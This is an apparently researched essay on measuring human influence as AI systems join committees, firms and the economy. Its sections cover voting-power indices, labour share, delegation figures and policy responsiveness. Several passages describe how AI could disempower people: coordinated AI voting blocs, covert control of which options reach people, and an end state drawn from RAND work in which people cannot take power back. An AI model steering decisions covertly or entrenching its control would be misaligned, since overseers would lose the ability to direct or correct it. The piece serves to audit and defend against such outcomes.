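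Oberman avoids the list by considering every possible set of wishes, but this makes many people impossible to rank. For example, a rich person who cannot leave the house does better than a poor person who can travel under some sets of wishes and worse under others. Getting a single number requires choosing which wishes to use, and Oberman's index uses the ones the person had at the start. The model does not cover cases where the adviser changes what the person wants.

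#### Unknown effects

To use any of these formulas, we need to know what would happen if a person acted differently. The inventor of a toy example can decide this, but nobody knows it for a citizen dealing with a tax authority. People may also be wrong about their own influence. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent's estimate of its empowerment is only as good as its model of the world. If the institution under study supplies that model, it may have reasons to prefer one that makes it look good.

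One remedy is to experiment. Klyubin and colleagues note that choosing actions at random reveals their effects. Researchers could, for example, send an agency many requests, randomly vary what they ask for, and see whether the agency's decisions change.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using ordinary records instead. If outcomes depend on what people want, an observer can learn something about a person's goal by watching what happens to them. They call this *goal revelation*, and show that it is at least

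d = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is how often people get what they are pursuing and q is how often they would get it by chance. Suppose an office handles eight kinds of request, 80% of applicants get what they asked for, and each decision satisfies one kind of request on average. Then p is 0.8, q is one eighth, and goal revelation is at least 1.7 bits out of a possible 3. If only one applicant in eight succeeded, the formula would give zero.

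Goal revelation can be high even if people never get what they want. In another of the paper's examples, a person with two possible goals attains the one they choose 90% of the time, and goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the controls, each choice leads to the wrong goal and the person never succeeds, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. Any report of goal revelation therefore has to include the success rate. Both figures leave out people who have stopped asking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that the measurement would become unreliable if the system's rewards depended on it.

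#### Options people cannot understand

A benefits office could offer 200 different schemes and leave applicants to work out which one suits them. The empowerment measure would give this 7.6 bits, because it assumes that people can use every option perfectly. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for mistakes. Suppose a person is twenty times as likely to pick the scheme they want as each of the others. Their power is then about 1.6 bits with four schemes, peaks at about 2.4 bits with nineteen, and falls to 0.7 bits with 200.

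This is an advantage of the measure, but it requires a model of how well people choose, which is hard to obtain and easy to get wrong. An AI adviser could also help applicants find the right scheme. This would increase their capabilities but also their reliance on the adviser, so they might be able to guarantee less without good advice.

#### Skills that decay

Oberman's model keeps a person's unaided abilities fixed, although Oberman acknowledges that skills fade with disuse. Suppose a driver could once find the way alone on every trip, and now follows an assistant's directions 40% of the time. In the model, the driver can still guarantee a 60% success rate. If disuse has lowered their unaided success rate to 70%, the true guarantee is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Wiping the assistant's memory might reduce the driver's reliance but would not restore the skill.

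Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to partly prevent people from becoming too dependent on an AI system that maximises human power. The system could assume a small chance that it will stop working or start to work against people, which would give it a reason to limit their dependence. The simplest way to measure this dependence is to turn the system off from time to time and record how well people manage without it.

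## How can people's share in a collective decision be measured?

Measures of one person's power leave out what people can do only together. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, examines which groups can get their way. The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced the central idea, the *decisive coalition*, in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, as *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* recounts. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree, whatever the others want. If a council of five decides by majority, any three or more members form a decisive coalition.

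A *minimal coalition* is a decisive coalition that would stop being decisive if any member left. Any three of the five councillors form a minimal coalition, but four do not, because they would still have a majority if one of them left.

### Counting coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses these ideas to track how AI changes who decides. It proposes three measures: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of minimal coalitions, and who belongs to them.

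Suppose five people and four AI systems sit on a committee, each has one vote, and five votes carry a proposal. There are 126 minimal coalitions, each with five members. Every committee member belongs to 70 of them, so no member has an advantage. One coalition consists entirely of people, and none consists entirely of AI systems. The most common kind has three people and two AI systems, and there are 60 of these.

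Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways for people to lose influence, and each affects the measures differently. In one, an institution removes people from decisions. If two members left a council of five and nobody replaced them, the minimal coalitions would shrink from three people to two, though they would still be entirely human. In another, an institution admits AI systems as members. If four joined the original council, the minimal coalitions would grow from three members to five, but on average people would make up only 56% of them. People lose influence in both cases, but the coalitions shrink in one and grow in the other, so their size alone is a poor guide to human influence.

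The remaining route is *agenda control*, or power over which options reach those who decide. An AI system with this power can influence a decision without having a vote and without changing any of the three measures.

### How often one vote turns the result

The *Banzhaf index* shows how much difference a member makes more directly than counting coalitions does. It counts how often the member's vote would change the result if every combination of the other members' votes were equally likely. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 to criticise the county board of Nassau, in New York State. In Banzhaf's account, the six board members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could reach 16, but one of them could not reach it even with all three small members, so the small members could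 never change a result although they had a sixth of the votes. Banzhaf misunderstood some of the county's rules, but his arithmetic is right for these numbers.

For each member of the committee of nine, the other eight can vote in 256 ways. The member's vote decides the result when exactly four of the others vote yes, which happens in 70 of the 256. Each member, human or AI, therefore has a 27% chance of deciding the result.

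Now suppose the four AI systems are identical and always vote the same way, so that they act as one member with four votes. The five people can vote in 32 ways. The AI bloc turns the result in 30 of them, all except the two in which the people are unanimous. Each person faces 32 combinations of the bloc's vote and the other four people's votes, and can turn the result in only two:

- the bloc votes yes and the other four people vote no
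- the bloc votes no and the other four people vote yes

The bloc therefore has a 94% chance of making the difference, and each person has a 6% chance. These figures need not add up to a fixed total, as *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains, so analysts often divide each member's count by the sum of all the counts, which here is 30 + (5 × 2) = 40. On this normalised index, the AI bloc has 30/40, or 75%, and each person has 2/40, or 5%. Together, the five people have 56% of the votes but only 25% of the index.

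People's share in the decision shrinks faster as AI systems join. The following figures are for five people and a bloc of AI systems that always vote together, with decisions made by simple majority.

| AI votes | AI share of votes | AI share of the normalised index | Chance that one person's vote turns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| 2 of 7 | 29% | 33% | 25% |
| 4 of 9 | 44% | 75% | 6% |
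| 6 of 11 | 55% | 100% | 0% |

Going from two AI votes to four raises the AIs' share of votes by 16 percentage points and their share of the index by 42, so someone who tracked only seats would have little warning of the larger change.

Normalised figures can also mislead, because they always add up to 100%. If a ministry began to ignore the committee's decisions nine times out of ten, each member's chance of changing what happened would fall to a tenth of its former level, but the normalised index would stay the same. Anyone who uses the index should also publish the raw chances.

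A bigger share also doesn't always mean that people can do more. If the committee of nine raised the number of votes needed to pass a proposal from five to six, people's share of the index would rise from 25% to 43%. But the five people could no longer pass anything by themselves, and the AI bloc could veto any proposal. The list of minimal coalitions would show this, because every coalition on it would now include the bloc.

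Treating all combinations of votes as equally likely makes the index easy to calculate, but people don't vote at random. Suppose each person on the committee of nine has an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, while the AI bloc is equally likely to vote either way. The bloc's chance of changing the result falls from 94% to 67%, and each person's rises from 6% to 21%. If the five people always voted together, they would win every vote and the AI systems would have no power. The 75% figure therefore applies to a committee where the AI systems vote together and the people vote independently.

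### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state for this process, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The committee with six AI votes has reached it, since the AI bloc can pass anything alone. A whole society would reach it only if the same coalition could decide about schools, water, the army and everything else.

Arrow's best-known theorem leads to a similar result. Arrow proved that no method of combining the preferences of two or more people over three or more options can meet five plausible conditions, one of which is that nobody is a dictator (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters* (2023) describes a later result by Kirman and Sondermann that restates this in terms of coalitions. In any finite group, a method that meets the other four conditions makes one member decisive alone, and that member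 is the only minimal coalition.

The mathematical form of the end state, a single minimal coalition, does not show whether people have lost their influence to AI. We also need to know who belongs to the coalition and how large it is. A king whose word settles everything is a single minimal coalition, and so is the full membership of a committee that acts only when everyone agrees, where each member has a veto.

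In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse an end state controlled by AI. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't follow from the voting arithmetic. If someone outside a committee could still remove its AI members, the committee's end state could be reversed quickly.

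### Choosing the options

Suppose a five-person council has to pick one of ten sites for a hospital, and an AI system draws up a shortlist of two. Any three councillors can still settle the vote, and each still has a 38% chance of casting the deciding vote. But eight sites can no longer win, even if all five councillors would have preferred one of them. Boudreaux calls this kind of influence "practically invisible", because people don't know about the options the AI left out.

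Control of the shortlist can be enough to control the result. Imagine three councillors with these preferences:

- Councillor 1 prefers the north site to the east, and the east to the south.
- Councillor 2 prefers the east site to the south, and the south to the north.
- Councillor 3 prefers the south site to the north, and the north to the east.

Two of the three councillors prefer north to east, two prefer east to south, and two prefer south to north. An AI system that draws up a shortlist of two could make the north site win by listing north and east, the east site by listing east and south, or the south site by listing south and north. The AI system would choose the winner even though the councillors voted freely and every vote counted.

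If the AI system knows how the council would vote on each pair of sites, it can get any site chosen except one that would lose to all the others. This holds even when the council's preferences don't form a cycle.

A measure based on outcomes as well as votes would detect the shortlist. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) uses a person's *menu*, the set of outcomes they could bring about by changing their own request while everyone else's stayed the same. An official who chose alone from the ten sites would have a menu of ten, and the shortlist would cut it to two. In a yes-or-no vote, a member's menu contains both results if their vote is decisive and only one if it isn't. The raw Banzhaf figure is therefore the chance that the menu contains both.

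If all five councillors want the north site, none of them can change the result alone, so each has a menu of one site. The group's menu is larger, because the councillors could have any site on the list if they all asked for it. The shortlist reduces the group's menu from ten sites to two.

Counting lost options is still a crude measure. Eight of the ten sites might be on a flood plain, in which case the shortlist would have saved the council some work without excluding any site it would have wanted. A more informative measure is whether the shortlist would have changed if the councillors had wanted something else. An auditor can test this by changing the preferences given to the AI system and running it again.

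An AI system may influence a decision before there is a list of options. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI systems help to define what a decision is about, for instance by measuring need as a predicted cost. If the system that proposes hospital sites measures need by expected spending on treatment, it may overlook a poor district whose residents rarely see a doctor. The councillors could then examine all ten proposed sites without learning that a site left off the list would have served more sick people.

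### AI systems that vote together

The example of the AI bloc assumed that four identical systems always agree. Researchers have tested how far AI systems make the same mistakes, mostly because they wanted to know whether a panel of them is more reliable than one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation r between the errors of k judges into a number of independent votes:

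effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member.

Copies of one model are more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.70 between copies of a small model, which made ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Going from five copies to forty brought almost no improvement. Mixing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.40. When models gave wrong answers about Colombian law, they also chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know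 Colombian Law?* (2026).

The number of effective votes measures how much information a panel provides, not how much power its members have. Four AI systems that always agree provide no more information than one, but they still cast four votes, and voting together gives them more power over the outcome than they would have if they sometimes disagreed.

Each person has a 27% chance of changing the result when the committee's four AI systems vote independently, and a 6% chance when they always vote as one. Real systems may fall somewhere between, voting as one on some decisions and independently on the others. If they vote as one 39% of the time, which gives the same correlation that Kohli found, each person's chance is 19%. If they do so 70% of the time, which matches the correlation between Begin and colleagues' copies, it is 13%. These figures are only a rough guide, because systems that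 make similar errors on test questions might not vote alike on where to put a hospital.

Deciding when agreement is excessive is also hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared once the researchers allowed for some questions being harder than others. OpenAI's models did not seem correlated at all when compared only with each other, and their correlation appeared only as the researchers added models from other developers. If a comparison includes only similar models and they all fail a question, a shared weakness looks the same as a hard question. An auditor who compared only the AI systems on one committee could therefore miss a bloc, and would do better to include unrelated models.

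A simpler method is to record how often the AI members all vote against most of the people, and how often they win when they do. If each person's vote were a coin toss, the four AI members would win 15 out of every 16 such disagreements. This record would show whose votes decided the outcome, but not why the AI systems agreed or who was right.

### People who follow AI advice

A list of members can also exaggerate human influence. If one of the five people on the committee always voted as the AI bloc recommended, the bloc would in effect have five of the nine votes. It would then decide every outcome, and the other four people would have no power, although the list would still show a human majority.

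People could also come to vote alike even if no AI system has a vote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the possibility that if many people consult the same three to five models before deciding, their judgements will be only about as diverse as the models. A city council whose members all asked the same model about a planning application might behave like one voter.

RAND, which is developing audits of human agency, suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. Committees could also ask members to record a vote before and after seeing the AI system's advice. If members who first disagreed with the AI system regularly switched to its answer, counting them as independent would be misleading. But they might have switched for good reasons, so the change alone does not prove that they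 deferred.

### Institutions without a voting rule

Many important decisions never go to a vote. In a ministry, an AI system might draft an order, a minister sign it and a court strike it down. To calculate a Banzhaf index, an analyst first has to invent a voting rule to represent this process. If the rule requires both the AI system's draft and the minister's signature, each has a veto and half of the normalised index. These shares are the same whether the minister rewrites every draft or signs them all unread.

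Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose a method that treats the AI system as a voting rule and does not require a formal vote. The system receives a question and statements of what stakeholders want, and it produces an outcome. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students find university courses, with education authorities, parents' associations and universities as stakeholders. An auditor can change the statements and see what happens to the answers without knowing how the system works internally.

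Bachmann and colleagues take conditions that theorists use to judge voting rules and count how often a system violates them. One condition is that taking part should never make a stakeholder worse off. To test it, an auditor runs the system with and without the parents' statement and counts how often the parents would have preferred the answer they got by staying silent. Another condition is that the system should not choose an outcome if everyone prefers another available one. A practical version of this test compares the system's answer with the one it gives when it receives no statements. If everyone prefers the answer given without statements, the consultation made things worse.

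These tests are better at showing whether a system serves people than whether people influence it. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system can treat everyone equally by ignoring them all. Such a system would pass the participation test, because nobody would be worse off for taking part. It could also pass the test of unanimous preferences if it guessed well enough what people wanted.

To measure a stakeholder's influence, the auditor also has to change what the stakeholder asks for and count how often the answer moves towards the new request. AI systems often give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to repeat each run. Suppose the chatbot recommends different courses 10% of the time even when nothing has changed. If reversing the parents' request raises this to 12%, the parents have little influence. They have a lot if the rate rises to 60% and most of the changes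 are in the direction they asked for.

The same approach can reveal groups that always lose. If two members of a committee of three always agree, the third never wins a disagreement, but the ordinary Banzhaf index gives each of the three a third of the power. Bachmann and colleagues suggest looking at many decisions over time. By one standard of fairness, a group that makes up 30% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least 30% of the decisions.

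Bachmann and colleagues have not yet applied these tests to real systems, and somebody would still have to decide who counts as a stakeholder. They also leave out the company that controls the AI system, because its role is so different from everyone else's. This is a large omission for a measure of influence. The parents might seem influential in every test, but if the company can retrain the chatbot whenever it dislikes the answers, it can take that influence away.

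## Which economic figures show human influence?

People influence most economic decisions by working, buying and investing, rather than through committees. Nobody records what would have happened if they had wanted something else, so researchers cannot observe this influence directly. They need a *proxy*, a figure they can observe and use in its place. Some proposed proxies are official statistics that go back decades, while others have no agreed definition yet.

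### Labour's share of income

The labour share is the percentage of the value of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. It is a natural proxy for human influence because pay is a rough guide to how much employers need people, and most people get their spending money from work. In the United States it was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that it had stayed between about 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century.

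AI can explain only a small part of this fall. The share was 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Cost and price figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics imply that it had already fallen to about 55% by the start of 2024, so roughly four fifths of the fall came before then.

Even a sudden drop in the labour share may have little to do with machines. The share fell from 53.7% to 52.8% between the first and second quarters of 2026, although people worked slightly more hours. Businesses' prices rose at an annual rate of about 7% in the second quarter, while their labour costs per unit of output rose at only 0.9%, so they kept more of each sale. That was bad for workers, but it is not a sign that employers needed fewer of them.

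The Bureau's series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP. It leaves out general government, so it would not change if a ministry replaced all its clerks with AI. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a broader Commerce Department figure, the share of all domestic income that goes to pay and benefits. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60% for the past century comes from another source again. Readers who compare figures from different series could mistake a change of definition for a loss of influence.

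Self-employed income causes another problem, because nobody can say how much of it is pay for work and how much is profit. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people's work is paid at the same hourly rate as that of employees in the same sector. For example, a self-employed designer might work ten hours on a $10,000 job and have an AI system do the rest. If employees in the sector earn $50 an hour, the Bureau would count $500 of the $10,000 as labour income.

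The labour share also doesn't show which workers receive the money. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 clerks, each paid $50,000, with AI and gives its ten best engineers an extra $5 million each. Its wage bill stays the same, but the clerks have lost whatever leverage they had.

### Household spending

Household consumption as a share of output measures how much of what an economy produces goes to households. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 70% for the United States, using 2024 data. To keep that share, household spending would have to grow about as fast as output, which grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

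A fall in consumption's share of output can be harmless. A country that builds many railways and power stations consumes less of its output for a while, and its people may have voted for that investment.

People can also lose influence while the consumption share stays steady. A dollar spent from a government payment counts the same as a dollar spent from wages, although the government can stop the payment. US statisticians also count medical care that insurers or the government pay for, and an estimated rent for people who live in their own homes. If an AI assistant chose all of a family's food, furniture and holidays, recorded consumption might not change. The share is therefore better evidence of whom the economy serves than of who directs it.

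### Who owns the capital

As the labour share falls, it matters more who receives the rest of the income. Labour costs per unit of output at US non-financial corporations fell by 0.8% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while their profits per unit rose by 18.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

A hypothetical economy shows why the labour share alone is not enough to measure human influence. Output rises from 100 to 300 while wages fall from 60 to 30, and the rest of the output goes to the owners of capital. Households own 80% of the capital at first. Others own the remaining 20%, and they might be foreign investors or, one day, AI systems that hold property.

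| | Before | After, if households own 80% | After, if households own 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Capital income | 40 | 270 | 270 |
| Capital income of households | 32 | 216 | 54 |
| Total household income | 92 | 246 | 84 |
| Labour share | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Household share of all income | 92% | 82% | 28% |

The labour share falls to 10% in both cases. With wide ownership, household income more than doubles and households still receive most of what the economy earns. In the other case, household income falls by only 9%, which would look like a mild recession to someone tracking living standards alone, but households' share of all income falls from 92% to 28%.

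Total household income can rise while most households' income falls. Suppose the richest tenth of households receive 90% of households' capital income and a tenth of all wages. In the case where total household income rises to 246, the income of the other nine tenths falls from 57 to 49. Ownership figures therefore need to show how much each group owns, and preferably what kind of assets, since owning a house gives someone no control over a data centre.

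Ownership figures also don't measure control. A teacher whose pension fund holds shares in a thousand companies receives some of their profits but probably never votes on what any of them does. If the fund let an AI system cast its votes, the ownership figures would not change.

### Why wages can rise before they collapse

Wages can be a poor warning sign, because in Korinek and Suh's simulations they can rise for much of the time that machines are taking over. The model divides work into many tasks, and machines become able to do the simpler ones first. Wages depend on how quickly tasks are automated compared with how quickly machines are built. If some human tasks always remain too complex for machines and automation is slow enough, wages can rise indefinitely. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse, and this can start before the last task is automated.

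An example much simpler than their model shows how. Suppose building a house takes ten steps, and each step takes one worker a month. A hundred workers can build ten houses a month. Then robots arrive that can do 400 steps a month, but only the kinds they have learned. Once they can do five of the ten steps, the workers can concentrate on the other five, and the number of houses doubles. Employers who compete for workers will pay each one roughly what an additional worker would add to output.

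| Steps robots can do | Houses built per month | Houses an additional worker would add | Houses built without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 7 of 10 | 33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 9 of 10 | 50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 of 10 | 50 | 0.10 | 40 |

Wages more than triple by the time robots can do seven steps, because people are the bottleneck and each hour of their work allows more houses to be built. When robots can do nine steps, people are no longer the bottleneck, since fifty workers are enough for the last step and the other fifty compete with robots on the rest. An additional worker now adds only one step, or a tenth of a house. Since anyone can do the last step, employers don't have to pay more for it, and all wages fall by 70% while output is at a record. If robots then became cheaper, wages would fall further, because no employer would pay a worker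 more than a robot costs for the same step.

When wages fall depends on how many robots there are. If the robots could together carry out 1,000 steps a month, people would still be the bottleneck after robots had learned nine of the ten steps, and wages would reach ten times their original level. Wages would then fall by 90% when robots learned the last step.

Wages are therefore a late warning. In the example, they were still rising when robots could do most of the work. In the United States, hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and hours worked rose by 0.2%. Reuters reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, but that there were signs of it replacing younger and less experienced ones. These figures show that pay and hours have not already collapsed. They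 cannot distinguish an economy in which AI will always require human workers from one in which it is starting to replace them while wages are still rising.

### AI's share of output

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of GDP that AI produces, separately from labour and capital. The earnings from an AI system now mostly count as profit, like the earnings from a warehouse.

It is hard to decide how much of a firm's output to credit to AI. A law firm might sell $100,000 worth of contracts, pay an AI company $1,000, pay its only lawyer $20,000 and keep $79,000. AI's share is 1% if we count only what the firm pays for AI, but 80% if we count everything that doesn't go to a worker. A third method is to estimate how much of its sales the firm would lose without AI. If the lawyer alone could produce a tenth as many contracts, the loss would be 90%. But if no contract is valid without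 the lawyer's signature, the firm would lose 100% without the lawyer, and the two contributions would add up to 190%.

No formula can fix this, because each needs the other. A statistical office could still pick one method and watch the trend, but some methods would give a misleading trend. If the AI company halved its price and the law firm kept using the AI as before, AI's share by the first method would fall from 1% to 0.5%. That method could therefore show AI's share of the economy falling even while AI was taking over more of it.

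### What AI still needs from people

Mohseni recommends tracking how much of what AI systems need, including labour, chips and power, still requires people. This would quantify the AI's independence in the bargaining model. It is more clearly connected to leverage than the other economic proxies because it measures how much people could still withhold.

In the house-building example, independence is zero until robots learn the last step, and then it jumps to 0.8, since robots alone can build 40 of the 50 houses. When robots can do nine of the ten steps, wages have already collapsed, but the workers could still stop all building if they refused together to do the tenth. Their low pay would not reflect this leverage as a group. Any one worker could still demand little alone, which the independence figure would not show.

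Measuring AI systems' independence from human work would mean following each supply chain and asking what would happen if people stopped working. The answer depends on the period, so a single figure without a time limit would mean very little. A power station might need its staff within days, whereas a data centre could run on its existing chips for years after the last chip factory closed. AI systems might be fairly independent over a month and completely dependent over twenty years.

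Averages can also understate how much AI systems depend on people. Suppose that without people, AI systems could keep 95% of their power supply and 90% of their repairs going but could make no new chips. The average is about 62%, but output would fall to zero once the existing chips wore out. Auditors can make the opposite mistake if they treat the last human step in a chain as a permanent safeguard, since a company may later automate it. They should therefore list the steps that still require people and track machines' progress on each.

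Strikes, epidemics and staff shortages may already provide some evidence of how long factories and power stations can keep going with few people. Operators could also run tests with a reduced crew. These tests would show only what today's equipment can do, whereas an AI system with enough money might buy better equipment before anyone stopped work.

### Decisions and spending inside firms

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. This fraction depends heavily on what counts as one decision. If a bank's AI system approves 10,000 loans of $20,000 each while the bank's directors approve one $2 billion merger, AI has made more than 99.9% of the decisions but allocated only about 9% of the money. If the directors also wrote the lending rules, the AI system is applying their choice 10,000 times, and they could quickly change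 all future loans by revising the rules.

It is also hard to tell who "mainly" made a decision. A manager who signs whatever the AI system recommends is officially the decision-maker, so a firm needs the same checks as a committee, such as counting how often people override the system.

They also propose tracking how much AI systems spend without human supervision. Money is easier to count than decisions, and a firm's payment records should show who approved what. But computers have bought shares and advertising space without individual approval for years, so the starting point is well above zero. People can also approve purchases without really checking them. A clerk who has to approve 2,000 AI purchases in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that repeated requests for approval may lead users to pay less attention, according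 to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). A firm that reports its unapproved spending should therefore also report how long approvals take and how often people refuse. It could also include a few test purchases that people should refuse and count how many they approve.

One direct measure of delegation is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't show who made the decisions. If researchers chose the question and could stop the project, Claude might have led most of the work without reducing their influence over its direction. But if Claude also chose which results they saw, they might have lost more influence than the 26% suggests.

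Anthropic also sorts people's use of Claude into automated use, where they hand over a task, and assisted use, where they work on it with Claude. This helps to show how people work, but it is a poor guide to how much influence they keep. A tourist who has a menu translated has automated a task without giving up anything that matters, while a minister who spends a week discussing a budget with Claude counts as assisted but may come away with different priorities.

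For *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than twenty companies in industries including healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, they interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025. EconoTimes reports that workers came to spend more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The skills their jobs required did not change in any consistent way.

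The companies were leading adopters running early experiments, so they are not typical, and the interviews predate the current AI models. The move into supervision could also mean either more human influence or less. Suppose an insurance clerk who used to handle 50 claims a day now supervises a system that handles 500. She can affect ten times as many claims but has less than a minute for each, instead of almost ten. If the company also needs only one clerk instead of ten, it loses nine people who could have objected to an unfair rule.

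### How fast firms will hand over work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But a hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

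Productivity figures so far fit this view. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, barely above the 2.2% average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The annual rate was 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, but a single quarter is weak evidence of a new trend. Another MIT study projects that by 2029 AI will have a success rate of 80% to 95% on most of the tasks examined, at a minimally acceptable quality. It still predicts a "rising tide" that gives workers time to adapt, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026).

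Disappointing returns from AI, which people also cite, are weaker evidence of human influence than they seem, because a firm can give up influence and gain nothing. Krass, writing for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, mentions a 2025 report in which 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI. If a retailer lets an AI system choose its suppliers and its profits stay the same, the return is zero even though people no longer make that choice.

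Change was faster at Anthropic, where the AI-led share of research rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in half a year. But AI developers are unusual because their staff know the tools well and computers can check the results of much of their work. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such checkable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. It would be unwise to predict the pace of change in hospitals or courts from that of an AI company.

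The dispute affects which proxies would give useful warning. If organisations set the pace of delegation, the level reported in surveys should rise slowly and give years of notice, while tests of what AI can do would cause alarm too early. If firms instead rushed to copy a successful rival, the survey results could come too late.

Organisations that change slowly may also hold back the economy less than Kapoor and colleagues expect, because new firms can start without old procedures. Suppose AI systems make nearly all the decisions in firms that produce 2% of output and none in the rest. A survey of existing firms would find almost no delegation to AI. But if the AI-run firms grew by 50% a year and the others by 2%, the AI-run firms would produce half of all output in about ten years, even if no other firm changed how it worked.

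## Which political figures show human influence?

Governments leave better records than firms of what people asked for and what they got. For decades, polling companies have asked the public about proposed laws, and anyone can check which ones passed. Political scientists call the link between public support for a policy and its chance of adoption *policy responsiveness*. Measuring this link is the best-developed way to assess political influence, although researchers still disagree about the most famous result.

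### Do governments follow public opinion?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published that result in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles, recorded where major interest groups stood, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

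A policy was more likely to be adopted when it had more support from average citizens, from the affluent or from interest groups. But when Gilens and Page used one statistical model to estimate the effect of each group's support while holding the other two constant, the estimated effect was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and only 0.03 for average citizens. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

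The effects of two groups are hard to separate when the groups want nearly the same things. The correlation between the preferences of average and affluent citizens was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey errors. Bashir (2015) tested their method on simulated data with known effects. When average citizens had a true effect of 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method estimated it as essentially zero in over a fifth of trials. Gilens and Page's model also explains less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes.

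*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, used the same data but counted how often each group got its way. Majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies. On the other 185, the affluent won 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, which looks close to equality.

However, people can win without influence. Most proposals fail, and the middle opposed change more often than the affluent did. The government adopted 60 of the 185 disputed proposals. If it had ignored both groups and picked 60 at random, the middle would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87, the reverse of what happened. The adoption rates are more informative. Proposals that only the affluent favoured passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only the middle favoured. If this difference is not due to chance, the affluent had a real advantage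 but were far from dominant.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

In earlier work, Gilens tried to separate the groups by looking only at policies where their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this approach is misleading. Four invented policies show the problem.

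| Policy | Support among the affluent | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 35% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 45% |

Between A and B, the two policies that the affluent like more than the poor do, the chance of adoption rises with support among the poor. The same is true of C and D. Across all four policies, however, the chance of adoption rises with support among the affluent, while a straight line fitted against support among the poor is flat, so the poor seem to have no influence. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that exists within each group disappears when the groups are combined.

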